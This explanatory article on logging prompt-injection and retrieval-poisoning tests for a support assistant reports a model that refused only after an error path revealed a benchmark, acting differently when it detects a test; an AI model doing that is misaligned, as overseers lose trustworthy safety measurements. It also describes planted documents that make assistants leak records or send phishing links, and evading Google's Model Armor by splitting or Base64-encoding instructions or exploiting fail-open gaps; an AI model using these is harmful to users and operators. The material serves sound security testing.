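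Wei and colleagues also varied the text that the assistant had read before the attack. In a sample of eight cases, the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 was 50.0% in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% in 64-turn conversations. In another eight cases, the assistant leaked all 40 planted secrets when its files identified colleagues by name, but only 19 when the files used job titles. Both samples are tiny, though the second difference is hard to dismiss. The team suggests that the names let the assistant match the sender of a malicious email to a known colleague. A tester who anonymises the files to protect real people could therefore make the assistant look safer than it is.

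The largest of these studies, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), measured safety without any attacks. It tested six models for bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and scored 60,112 answers. On average, two of the three scaffolds lowered safety scores by 0.8 points compared with asking the model directly. The third, map-reduce, lowered them by 7.3 points. It splits a question among several model calls and combines their answers. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so most of the sub-agents were answering a different question. A reader could find this fault in a log of the text sent to each sub-agent, but not in a log of the user's question alone.

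The averages also hid large changes in individual models' scores. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The choice of scaffold explained just 0.5% of the overall variation in outcomes, but that figure is a poor guide to how a scaffold will affect any one model.

Competence at ordinary tasks may explain some of the differences between scaffolds that run the same model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a coding test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks with one scaffold and six with another, though these counts are too small to give a reliable ratio. An agent that can't finish its user's task may not be able to finish the attacker's either, and its low attack success rate would then be weak evidence of good defences. Consistent with this, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding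 Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that, among agents with the same scaffold, those with more capable models were more susceptible to its attack.

### Prompts that change during testing

Testers rarely keep the first prompt they write. A developer may reword the system prompt until the assistant resists more attacks, and a tester may rework the planted guide until the attack succeeds. Both practices are legitimate, but the final percentage means little without a record of the revisions.

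Suppose the company tries 20 wordings of the system prompt against the same 50 attacks, and the attacks' true success rate is 20% with every wording. The best of the 20 will typically show a rate of about 10% by luck alone. If the company reports only that wording, it will seem to have halved the success rate. A reader who knows about the other 19 can see that the drop may be luck.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends in *Best Practice* that evaluators record each change they make, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. They should also record the settings they discarded and label which runs were for debugging or development and which were final. The guidance divides test items into three sets with no overlap: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks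 at until the final run. It does not cover adversarial or agent tests, but tuning and testing on the same items creates the same statistical problem there.

Keeping test items separate from those used in tuning is necessary but may not be enough. Litvak tuned some of the email agents' prompts to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. At best, the agents caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. But 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test data had matching domains, which made the rule look unusually good. When attackers registered a domain and used it for both the sender and the link, the tuned prompts' detection rate fell by up to half. Holding back a random fifth of the original emails would probably not have exposed this weakness, because those emails would have had the same pattern. The final test set should therefore include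 some kinds of attack that were not used in tuning.

If the tester refines the printer guide against version 14 of the template and then tries it on version 15, the success rate may drop only because the guide was tailored to version 14. The log should show which version the tester tuned each attack against, and a fair comparison would give the attacker the same chance to adapt to both versions.

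### Cues that reveal a test

Text that a scaffold adds can reveal to the model that it is being tested. In *Introducing Docent*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used their transcript-analysis tool on runs of AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents will help with harmful tasks. They looked for cases where an agent had tried to open files that did not exist. In one case, the error message contained a file path beginning `benchmark/harmful_tools/`. After reading it, the model refused the user's request to plagiarise a short story.

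The researchers then changed the path in the transcript to `tools/` and let the agent continue from there. This time Claude did not refuse. A single transcript can't show how far such messages shifted AgentHarm's scores, and Claude might also have responded differently in a repeat without the edit. But the result is worrying, because a model that refuses when it notices a test will look safer than it is in use. According to Docent's home page, *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, the agent in AgentHarm frequently suggests that it is in an evaluation environment.

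A copy of the system prompt would not have revealed the path, which entered the conversation only when a tool failed. Testers therefore need to log the full text of every model call, including error messages. Before the main run, they can search that text for words such as "benchmark" and "harmful", and for less obvious cues like a customer named "Test User" or an inbox with only one email. The International Network also asks evaluators to report any output stating that the model is being tested, and warns that the absence of such statements does not prove the model hasn't detected the test. If testers find a cue late, they can follow Meng and colleagues and rerun the affected trials with only that text changed, ideally several times with and without the cue.

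## Recording what the system retrieved

A log of every model call shows whether the planted printer guide was in the prompt. If the guide is missing, the log doesn't show which of about eight possible steps dropped it. To find out, the tester needs the search system's settings and intermediate results.

### From document to prompt

The system prepares text for retrieval before anyone asks a question. When a customer attaches a file to a ticket, software splits the text into chunks of anywhere from a sentence or two to a few hundred words. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these lists in an index.

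When an employee asks about the printer, the system may first rewrite the question, for example to replace "it" with the printer's name. It then embeds the question and takes the chunks with the most similar embeddings, often five or ten. Some systems drop any chunk that scores below a threshold. Others fetch a longer list and pass it to a reranker, which reads the question and each chunk together and keeps the best few. A permission check removes documents that the employee isn't allowed to see. Finally, the scaffold puts the remaining chunks into the prompt and cuts whatever doesn't fit.

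The run record should include the settings of each step, because any of them can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it would be against the real product.

| Step | What to record | Why the attack may seem to fail | Why it may seem to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | A dated snapshot, with the planted documents marked | The index has not yet picked up the guide | The test collection has few genuine documents about printers |
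| Chunking | Chunk size, overlap and method | The split separates the instruction from the text about printers | The test uses larger chunks than the product |
| Embedding | Model, version, precision and input limit | The tester tuned the guide for another embedding model | The tester tuned it for this one, which an outsider could not identify |
| Query rewriting | The rewriting prompt and the query actually searched | The new query no longer matches the guide | The tester's question repeats the guide's wording |
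| Search | Number of results, similarity measure and score threshold | The guide ranks sixth and the system takes five | The test returns more results than the product |
| Reranking | Model, any fine-tuning, and number of chunks in and out | The reranker drops a guide that the search had found | The test setup has no reranker and the product does |
| Permissions | The account's access rights, and when the check runs | The test account can't see customer attachments | The test account can see everything |
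| Truncation | The space allowed and the order of the chunks | The cut removes the guide, or only its last lines | A short test conversation leaves more room than a real one |

It is easy to overlook when the system checks permissions. Suppose the search returns the top five chunks and the employee has access to only two of them. If the check runs after the search, only those two chunks reach the model. If it runs before, the search fills all five places from documents the employee can open, and the planted guide may be among the extra three.

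Large systems usually run an approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons to save time. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) found that such searches can return identical results every time, so the search algorithm may cause less variation between runs than testers expect. However, changes in numerical precision did shift the embeddings, so the run record must include the embedding model's precision as well as the main model's.

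### Two probabilities behind one success rate

For an attack through a planted document to succeed, the text must reach the model and the model must act on it:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(act | reach)

The reach rate is P(reach), and the action rate is P(act | reach), the probability that the model acts on the text once it is in the prompt.

Suppose two versions of the support assistant each leak the customer's record in 30 of 200 trials, an attack success rate of 15%. In version A, the guide reaches the model in 60 trials and the model follows it in 30 of those (0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15). In version B, the guide reaches the model in 150 trials and the model follows it in 30 of those (0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15).

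Version A's weak point is the model, so the company might start with a stricter system prompt. If that lowered the action rate to version B's 0.20, the success rate would fall to 6%. Version B's weak point is the search, so the company could move customer attachments into a separate collection. If that lowered the reach rate to version A's 0.30, the success rate would also fall to 6%.

Version A is probably more worrying, because its resistance to the attack depends on the guide ranking badly. If a developer increased the number of results, or an attacker wrote a better guide, and the reach rate rose to 0.75, the success rate would rise to 37.5%. An attacker who always got the guide into the prompt would succeed half the time against version A and a fifth of the time against version B. These projections are rough, because version A's action rate comes from only 60 trials (95% confidence interval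 about 38% to 62%), and because changing the search also changes what else the model reads, which can alter the action rate.

Published results show the same ambiguity. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted false answers to factual questions and counted an attack as successful if the system repeated the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with Wikipedia passages, two of its comparison attacks succeeded 3% and 2% of the time. The 3% attack planted copies of the question, which the search always returned but which contained no answer for the model to repeat. The 2% attack planted text optimised to sway the model, but the search never returned it. Its successes presumably came from the model's own mistakes or from loose matching of answers. The formula does not account for such background successes, so testers should also run the questions without any planted text.

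*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports both stages for an agent that searches a real company's emails. The test planted one malicious email and measured how often the agent sent out a phishing link. With GPT-4o as the model, an email that began with a copy of the user's question reached the agent 56% of the time and succeeded 38% of the time. An email that began with ten tokens chosen to match the question's embedding always reached the agent and succeeded 66% of the time. Dividing success by reach gives the action rate, which is how often the agent sent the link once the email had reached it. The action rates were 0.68 and 0.66, so the second email succeeded more often almost entirely because the search retrieved it more often. With GPT-4o-mini, the action rates were 0.81 and 0.64, so the emails differed at both stages. The test used only ten questions,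 repeated five times each, and the action rates are approximate.

The copied question worked less well than one might expect because the agent often rewrote the user's question before searching. A log of only the user's words would not have shown the rewriting.

Some papers use "attack success rate" to mean the reach rate alone. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the search returns at least one planted document. By that definition, version A would score 30% and version B 75%.

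### What the trial log needs

To separate the two rates, the trial log has to give the identifier, rank and score of every chunk that the system supplied to the model. It helps to keep the near misses as well. An invented entry for the support assistant, where the reranker keeps three chunks, might look like this:

| Chunk | Rank in search | Rank after reranking | Reranker score | In the prompt |
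| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printer manual, part 12 | 2 | 1 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Planted guide, part 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Old ticket, part 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Planted guide, part 2 (the instruction) | 4 | 9 | 0.22 | No |

A log that listed only document names would show the planted guide in the prompt, so a reader would credit the model with resisting an instruction it never saw.

The score of the lowest-scoring chunk retrieved (0.71 here) shows how much competition the planted text faced. Chang and colleagues measured this competition as the similarity between the question and the fifth-ranked genuine document. On one large collection of web passages, that similarity averaged 0.75 for questions where the planted text ranked in the top five and was as high as 0.82 for questions where the planted text did not.

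The log must also record which planted document belongs to which trial. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for every question in a medical collection, all at once. One search method returned a document planted for the current question in 80.5% of cases, but returned some planted document in 96.6%. A tester who plants 50 guides for 50 questions at once could also find guides retrieved for the wrong questions. Planting them one at a time avoids this but takes longer.

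Records like these let testers trace a failure to one step. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for ordinary wrong answers by tracking preprocessing, retrieval, packing (fitting the passages into the prompt) and generation separately. Filters that scan retrieved text can also remove chunks, so they need their own entries.

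### Experiments on poisoned collections

Most experiments in this area plant false facts rather than instructions, so they are better evidence about the reach rate than about how often a model would obey a command to send an email.

#### The original result and later benchmarks

In its main test, *PoisonedRAG* planted five texts per question among 2.7 million genuine ones and succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions sample. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, it still succeeded on 95%. The conditions favoured the attacker because the system retrieved only five texts, the same number the attacker planted, so almost all the results were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the results contain more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

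*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on 15 datasets. The same attack succeeded on only 62% of its Natural Questions sample, compared with 97% in the original study. Differences in retrieval can't explain the gap, because the F1 score was 0.96 in both studies. F1 combines the share of results that are planted with the share of planted texts that the search finds. The two studies also used different models and different judges. Google has since retired PaLM 2, the model used in the original study, so an exact repeat is no longer possible.

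The benchmark also added genuine passages containing the correct answer. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra passages and to 3% with a large number. At the medium level, the retrieval score halved, from 0.96 to 0.48, while the success rate fell to about a sixth of its original value. The correct passages probably pushed planted texts out of the results and outweighed some of those that remained.

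#### Collection size

The number of documents is a poor summary of a collection. Chang and colleagues tested 11 collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and found no correlation between collection size and their attack's success at reaching the top five results. The number of genuine documents that closely matched the question mattered more. They also found that a malicious instruction with no text added to help it rank never reached the top five in any collection. The printer guide would probably rank higher because most of it is about printers.

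Results from very small collections can still be misleading. *ToxicRAG* (2026) indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and added 100 planted ones, which made up nearly half the collection. The search returned a planted document for every question under all five attacks, although the count included documents planted for other questions. Success rates still ranged from 30% to 91%, depending on the attack and the model. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found a strong correlation between retrieval and success in its own tests. The two results are compatible because, when every attack reaches the model, only the action rate can distinguish one attack from another.

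#### The embedding model

*ToxicRAG* also compared four embedding models, and its own attack's success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 68% to 79%. But with the same embedding model, language model and number of results, the attack scored 88% in the main test and 71% in this comparison. That unexplained 17-point gap is larger than the range across embedding models, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that the choice of embedding model matters. The researchers acknowledge that they did not pin the model versions and that separate runs may have drawn different questions. Either could have caused the gap, but there isn't enough information in the records to tell.

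An attacker who tunes a document to one embedding model may fail against another. When Chang and colleagues tuned a prefix on a small Qwen embedding model and tested it on OpenAI's, the planted text ranked in the top five results only 10% of the time. If a report omits which embedding model the tester tuned against, readers could mistake a result like that for good security.

#### Rerankers and chunks

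Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker that cut 100 candidates to five. It changed which attack looked most dangerous:

| Attack | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CorruptRAG-AS, which presents the correct answer as outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG, version without access to the search model | 72.6% | 34.8% |
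| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |

Reproducing these numbers requires more than knowing that the reranker was on. The team had fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions from the same dataset, and the system added the user's question to every candidate before reranking. This removed the advantage of planted texts that already contained the question. The reranker also gave much less protection against attacks designed with rerankers in mind. An attack that required no access to the reranker succeeded 63.0% of the time, and one tuned on the reranker itself succeeded 72.2% of the time.

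*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern after chunking and reranking were added. With GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88.2% to 13.3%, while the paper's own attack stayed at about 92%. The comparison changed both steps together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

A separate measurement suggests that chunk size matters. For PoisonedRAG, a planted document's best chunk typically kept about 71% of the whole document's similarity score with 512-character chunks and 32% with 128-character chunks. Even the team's own attack had a lower success rate with the smaller chunks, at 80% to 85% compared with 89% to 94% for the larger ones (again with GPT-4o on Natural Questions). When the system embedded the whole document before splitting it, the rate at 128 characters dropped further, to between 70% and 74%. The run record should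 therefore include both the chunk size and the chunking method.

#### The number of results

Retrieving more results gives a planted text more chances to be included, but it also brings in more genuine text to compete with it. Experiments differ on which effect is stronger. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell once the system retrieved more than five results, since only five texts were planted. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions collection worked about equally well at any number of results. On the expanded collections, retrieving more results brought in more planted texts without raising the success rate of most attacks, although the two CorruptRAG attacks did improve on the medium-sized collection.

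Retrieved text may also be truncated before it reaches the model. *ToxicRAG* varied the number of results from 5 to 100 and notes that some of the text may not have fitted into the prompt at the upper end. A setting of "100 results" may therefore be accurate for the search but overstate how much text the prompt contained.

#### What the attacker knew

Many of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the exact question. Sung and colleagues tested how much of the question the attacker needs to know, using longer questions from a scientific collection and five planted documents per question. Documents containing two random words from the question reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions, and documents containing four did so for 89.5%. The outsider attacking the support assistant could easily guess four words of a question about a printer fault. Still, a report should record whether the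 tester wrote the guide before or after choosing the question.

### Live web search

An assistant that searches the web has no collection to snapshot, and both the search engine's ranking and the pages can change between trials. A list of web addresses is not enough to record what the assistant retrieved, because a page may change before anyone checks it, or its server may send different versions to different visitors.

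The tester therefore has to archive each search as it happens:

- the query as sent, the search provider, the time, and any language or location setting
- the addresses returned, in order, with their summaries
- each page as fetched
- the text that software extracted from the page, before and after any cut

The report should include a separate copy of the extracted text because one extraction tool might keep an instruction hidden in a page's code while another removes it.

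*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how to run a controlled test under these conditions. A fifth of its 300 test cases are prompt injections, and the rest cover risks such as misinformation and hidden advertising. For each question, the system fetched five real Google results, cut each page to 2,000 tokens and added one unreliable page at the end of the list. The team recorded the dates of its experiments and stored the search results so that different models would see the same ones.

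GPT-4.1-mini produced the unsafe outcome in 90.5% of trials when it received the results of one search, and in 57.4% when it used a research scaffold that could search repeatedly. The planted page was always among the first results, so these rates measure how often the model acted unsafely once the page was retrieved, not how often such a page would appear in a real search. The unsafe outcome was also more common when the system returned fewer genuine results, so the figures depend partly on the choice of five.

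Stored results work less well for agents that write their own queries, because a new model may search for something that has no stored result. When Dong and colleagues added two Claude models two months later, they reused stored results where they had them. For new queries, the system has to fetch live pages, and the log should mark each result as archived or live.

Measuring the reach rate on the open web is harder still. A tester could measure it directly by publishing a malicious page and pushing it up the rankings, but Dong and colleagues rejected this method because it could harm ordinary users. A tester can instead insert the page into archived results at a stated rank and report the outcome as an action rate, but the reach rate remains unknown.

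## Recording whether a safety filter intervened

Even if the search returns the planted printer guide, a safety filter may block it before the model reads it. The employee then sees an apology, an error message or sometimes an ordinary answer about printers. Any of four events could have produced that reply.

| Event | What happened | What the employee may see | Evidence in the trial log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
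| Model refusal | The model read the instruction and declined to follow it | An apology, or just an answer about printers | The full prompt and the model's own output |
| Filter block | A filter stopped the prompt or the reply | A fixed message | A filter match, and no model output if the filter stopped the prompt |
| Filter alteration | A filter masked or removed some text and let the rest through | An ordinary answer | Different text before and after the filter |
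| Technical error | A filter or another component failed | An error message, or an ordinary answer if the request carried on | A skipped or failed check |

The wording of a reply does not reliably show whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gives an example of a filter block in which the user sees "I cannot generate content of that nature", which sounds like a model refusing. Developers can also write their own block messages. A tester who searched the replies for words like "cannot" would count the Model Armor block as a refusal, and the company would credit the model with resistance it may not have.

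Several of these events can occur in one trial. If the model emails the customer's record and an output filter then blocks the reply, the employee sees a block, but the data has already leaked. The judge therefore has to check what the attack did as well as whether a filter intervened.

### Where the filter sits

Model Armor is a Google Cloud service that screens text for prompt injection, malicious links, sensitive data and harmful content. It works with models from Google and other companies, and Google documents its results in unusual detail. Developers can connect it to an application in many ways, and the text it screens depends on the connection.

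A filter can inspect the user's message, the retrieved passages and tool results, the model's tool calls, or the final reply. An input filter can catch the printer guide only if it sees the retrieved passages. Gateways (software that relays requests to a model) differ in what they send to the filter. According to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, Kong's plugin usually sends Model Armor only the last user message. agentgateway's *Google Model Armor* says that agentgateway sends the system prompt, the messages and the results of tool calls by default. If the support assistant retrieved the guide through a search tool, agentgateway would normally send it for screening and Kong's plugin probably wouldn't, even with identical Model Armor settings. A run record that said only "Model Armor enabled" would not show this difference.

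Google's own integrations have gaps too:

- For agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two, Google Cloud screens tool calls and their results but not the list of available tools. An attack hidden in a tool's description would get through.
- In Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, Model Armor screens the main assistant and the agents that employees build in the app. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, it does not screen custom agents that an organisation has built with other tools.
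- On Agent Gateway, which controls traffic to and from agents, the check on client requests covers only agents built with Google's own development kit, as Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* explains.

The log can be misleading even when a filter screens retrieved text. Some integrations check retrieved passages and web search results, but a block at this stage appears in the log as `SANITIZE_USER_PROMPT`, according to Google Cloud's *Overview* of these integrations. A reader might conclude that the employee typed the attack.

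The connection also determines whether a filter blocks text or alters it. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* describes a gateway that lets the request continue with the masked text when Model Armor detects sensitive data and produces a masked version. Gemini Enterprise blocks the request instead, but if an uploaded file violates the policy, it discards the file and sends the request without it. An employee who uploaded the printer guide might then get a sensible answer from a model that never received it.

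The trial log should therefore contain the exact text sent to the filter and the text it returned. The input matters because a filter can run without error and still miss an attack. Google Cloud warns that Model Armor checks each message separately, without the conversation history, and does not decode text in formats such as Base64, so an attacker might evade it by splitting an instruction across two messages or encoding it.

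### Reading a Model Armor result

Model Armor returns a structured record after each check, which Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines field by field. The most important fields for a security test are these:

- `filterMatchState` is the overall verdict. It is `MATCH_FOUND` if at least one filter matched and `NO_MATCH_FOUND` if none did.
- `filterResults` holds a separate result for each filter. One filter covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks.
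- `confidenceLevel` shows how strongly the content matched, for the filters that grade their findings.
- `executionState` shows whether a particular filter ran (`EXECUTION_SUCCESS`) or not (`EXECUTION_SKIPPED`).
- `invocationResult` summarises the execution of all the filters. `SUCCESS` means that all of them ran, `PARTIAL` that some skipped the text or failed, and `FAILURE` that all of them did.

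The overall verdict and the invocation result are independent, so a result can combine `NO_MATCH_FOUND` with `PARTIAL`. Google Cloud says `NO_MATCH_FOUND` means that the input passed all the filters, but this is true only if all the filters ran.

A filter can skip a text without anything being broken. Google Cloud sets a limit of 65,536 tokens, about 262,000 characters, for the prompt injection filter. If the filter finds a match in a longer text, it still reports one. If it finds nothing, it returns `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, because it can't vouch for the whole text. Suppose the tester hides the email instruction at the end of an 80,000-token printer manual and the application sends the whole manual through the filter. By Google's definitions, the result could include these values:

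| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Overall `filterMatchState` | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` |
| `invocationResult` | `PARTIAL` |
| Prompt injection filter, `executionState` | `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` |
| Prompt injection filter, message | Token limit exceeded |
| Malicious link filter, `executionState` | `EXECUTION_SUCCESS` |
| Malicious link filter, `matchState` | `NO_MATCH_FOUND` |

Only the filter for malicious links completed its check, and the manual contained no such links. Software that reads only the first line would record the attack as a pass, even though the relevant filter never finished checking it.

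A tester can call a trial a clean pass for prompt injection only if the prompt-injection filter's `executionState` is `EXECUTION_SUCCESS` and its `matchState` is `NO_MATCH_FOUND`. Any other result without a match is best recorded as "not screened", a third category alongside "matched" and "passed". *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications, likewise treats `PARTIAL` and `FAILURE` as indeterminate.

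Some filter limits may not produce a warning. Model Armor checks only the first 256 links in a text, and Google Cloud describes no status for marking the rest as skipped. The check might therefore appear complete even if the 257th link is malicious.

Two other fields are easy to misread. Customers can set their own `errorCode` for blocked content, so the code does not always indicate a technical error. A sample in Google Cloud's *SanitizeModelResponse policy* has the error code 890 and the message "get out", although every filter ran and one of them matched. `ignorePartialInvocationFailures` shows whether the customer has chosen to ignore partial failures. If it is true, an application may well treat a `PARTIAL` result as a pass, so the run record should include this field.

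### When an error lets the request through

When a safety filter breaks, a system that fails open lets the request continue, while one that fails closed stops it. Failing open keeps the product available during an outage, but an attack can then reach the model unscreened, and the reply won't show that this happened.

According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform processes Gemini requests without screening them if Model Armor is unavailable in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and responses. In blocking mode, the platform still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions or an exhausted quota.

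Other integrations behave differently:

- Gemini Enterprise lets the administrator choose. If the API setting is undefined, it fails closed, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. But the instructions for the web console tell administrators to switch a toggle off if they want to block requests during a failure, which suggests that the toggle may start in the fail-open position.
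- Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, fail closed by default in the web console. However, the sample configuration files in Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service* set `failOpen: true`, so a developer who copies them gets the opposite behaviour.
- For Agent Gateway, the sample in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* sets `failOpen: false`.
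- Apigee, Google's gateway for APIs, returns an error by default and continues only if the developer has set `continueOnError` to true.

Some requests also go through unscreened even when nothing has failed. The load balancer integration does not screen streamed replies, and it screens only the first answer when a model returns several alternatives.

Suppose the tester sends 300 attacks to the support assistant and 9 succeed, a rate of 3%. The logs show that the filter was unreachable for ten minutes, and that 30 of the attacks arrived in that time. All 9 successes were among those 30, so the success rate was 30% without the filter and zero with it. Rewording the system prompt might help a little, but the obvious fix is to make the application fail closed. If the report didn't record whether the filter ran on each trial, the company would see only the overall 3% rate.

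Testers need to set up this logging before the run. According to Promptfoo, replies from Gemini's API don't include detailed results for each filter, and a normal reply doesn't prove that any screening took place. The details are in Google's Cloud Logging, if someone has turned it on. Apigee records screening more directly, in a true-or-false variable called `requestSentToModelArmor`. On Agent Gateway, a trace ID links all the log entries for one request, so the tester can match a filter verdict to the right trial.

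A test can cause errors by exceeding the filter's quota. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 calls per minute, and screening both the prompt and the reply of an exchange takes two calls. A tester who runs more than 600 such exchanges a minute may start to receive quota errors, which are neither blocks nor refusals.

### Thresholds, modes and versions

"No match" means nothing reached the threshold set in the filter's template, which holds its saved settings. Model Armor offers three thresholds for prompt injection. `HIGH` flags only near-certain attacks, `MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` flags more, and `LOW_AND_ABOVE` flags anything even slightly suspicious. The same printer guide could therefore match under one template but not another.

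Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* includes sample results in which categories without a match have no confidence level, so a filter's output may not show that an attack fell just below the threshold. A tester who wants to compare thresholds could run the filter at `LOW_AND_ABOVE` without blocking, record the confidence level of each match, and work out afterwards which attacks a template with a higher confidence threshold would have missed.

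The template also sets the mode, which determines whether Model Armor logs a match and lets the text continue ("inspect only") or stops the text ("inspect and block"). The default depends on how the customer sets up the service. Google Cloud's command for adding Model Armor to every Gemini request in a project selects "inspect only", while a Gemini Enterprise template made in the web console blocks by default. `MATCH_FOUND` entries in a log therefore don't show that the filter stopped anything. When an application calls Model Armor's API directly, Model Armor only detects matches, and the application's own code must block the text.

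A tester can also switch off the production settings by accident. On Google's agent platform, a template named in the request overrides the project's general settings, called floor settings. If the tester's script names a template but the product relies on the floor settings, the test runs against a filter the product doesn't use.

#### Filter versions

Google updates the models behind its filters, so the run record needs a filter version for the same reason it needs a model snapshot. Customers can choose a version number or an alias. `STABLE`, the default, refers to the version recommended for production, and `LATEST` refers to the newest. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains that templates that use an alias switch to new versions automatically.

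The `STABLE` alias moved to version 3 in most regions on 18 September 2026, so two tests of the same template, one in August and one in October, could have used different filters. Announcements cannot replace a record of the version used, because Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* first gave 31 August as the date of this change and later "on or before September 25". The version also depends on the region, and `STABLE` still means version 1 in Seoul.

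A version number is more exact than an alias, but a filter can change without getting a new version number. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists two sets of changes under version 4, one from its release on 18 September and another from 12 November, even though Google Cloud describes a template with a specific version as having "fixed, unchanged behavior". The November update raised the detection rate for indirect prompt injection, tool calls and jailbreaks, so someone who tested the printer guide against version 4 in October may get a different verdict in December. Testers should record the date as well as the version. They can also send the filter a fixed set of attacks and harmless texts before and after the run, much like the sentinel questions for models.

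Google also plans to retire versions 1 and 2 on 17 December 2026 in the regions where newer ones have replaced them. After that, a template that names version 2 will still work, but Model Armor will use the stable version instead. The template's wording will not change, so the substitution will be visible only in the version listed in each result.

Length limits also change. The prompt injection filter could handle 2,000 tokens in May 2025, 10,000 from July 2025 and 65,536 from August 2026. It can now check a 20,000-token document in full, which it could not do at the start of August 2026.

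### Other providers and test tools

Other companies report similar events under different names, and the names don't always match the distinction between a refusal and a block.

| Service | Sign of a filter block | What a tester could misread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | `content_filter`, as an error code for prompts or a finish reason for replies | If the filter is down, the request completes unscreened, with an error entry in the filter results |
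| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | The action `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` | The same action covers masked text, and only the detailed assessment separates the two |
| OpenAI's API | The finish reason `content_filter` | A separate `refusal` field can hold the model's own refusal |
| Anthropic's API | The stop reason `refusal` | This marks a classifier's intervention, while the model's own refusal usually arrives as ordinary text |

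Anthropic's label is the most confusing of these because a script that counted stop reasons would record classifier blocks as "refusal" and miss most of the refusals by the model itself. The block may also trigger a fallback. It is safer to store each provider's original fields and add a common label, such as "filter block", in a separate column.

A test tool's labels can obscure what the filter did. Promptfoo marks a trial as flagged when Model Armor blocks a prompt sent to Gemini, but says it handles a blocked reply like any other provider error. A successful defence can therefore appear in the results as a technical fault, and a tester who discards errors would lose it. Promptfoo suggests calling Model Armor's API directly to test how it handles replies. When Promptfoo marks an attack test as passed, this shows only that the filter flagged the text, and in "inspect only" mode the attack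 would still have reached the model.

Apigee returns status code 400 when a filter matches and 500 when, for example, Model Armor is unavailable or its response is unreadable. If an application replaced both codes with "Something went wrong", the tester couldn't tell which had happened, so the tester should log the original code before the application rewrites it.

### What the model would do without the filter

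Suppose the tester makes 200 different attacks on the support assistant. The input filter blocks 150 of them, the model refuses 40, and 10 succeed. The attack success rate for the whole system is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Among the 50 attacks that got past the filter, the rate is 20%.

The 20% may differ from the attacks' success rate against the model without the filter, because the filter selected which attacks reached the model. The 50 that got through were harder than average for the model to resist if the filter mostly caught crude attacks, and easier if it mostly caught the strongest ones.

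Let q be the share of the 150 blocked attacks that would have succeeded without the filter. The unfiltered success rate is then

(50/200) × 0.20 + (150/200) × q = 0.05 + 0.75q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the unfiltered rate could be anywhere from 5% to 80%. It equals 20% only if q also happens to be 20%. Two very different models could produce the same results:

| | Model that needs the filter little | Model that depends on the filter |
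| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes among the 50 attacks that passed | 10 | 10 |
| Successes among the 150 blocked attacks, had they passed | 3 | 90 |
| Success rate with the filter | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate without the filter | 6.5% | 50% |

A filter outage would make little difference with the first model, but with the second, half the attacks would succeed until someone noticed. Neither rate shows how much the company relies on the filter. The system rate is still the right measure of how well the product resisted these attacks, and which denominator to use depends on the question.

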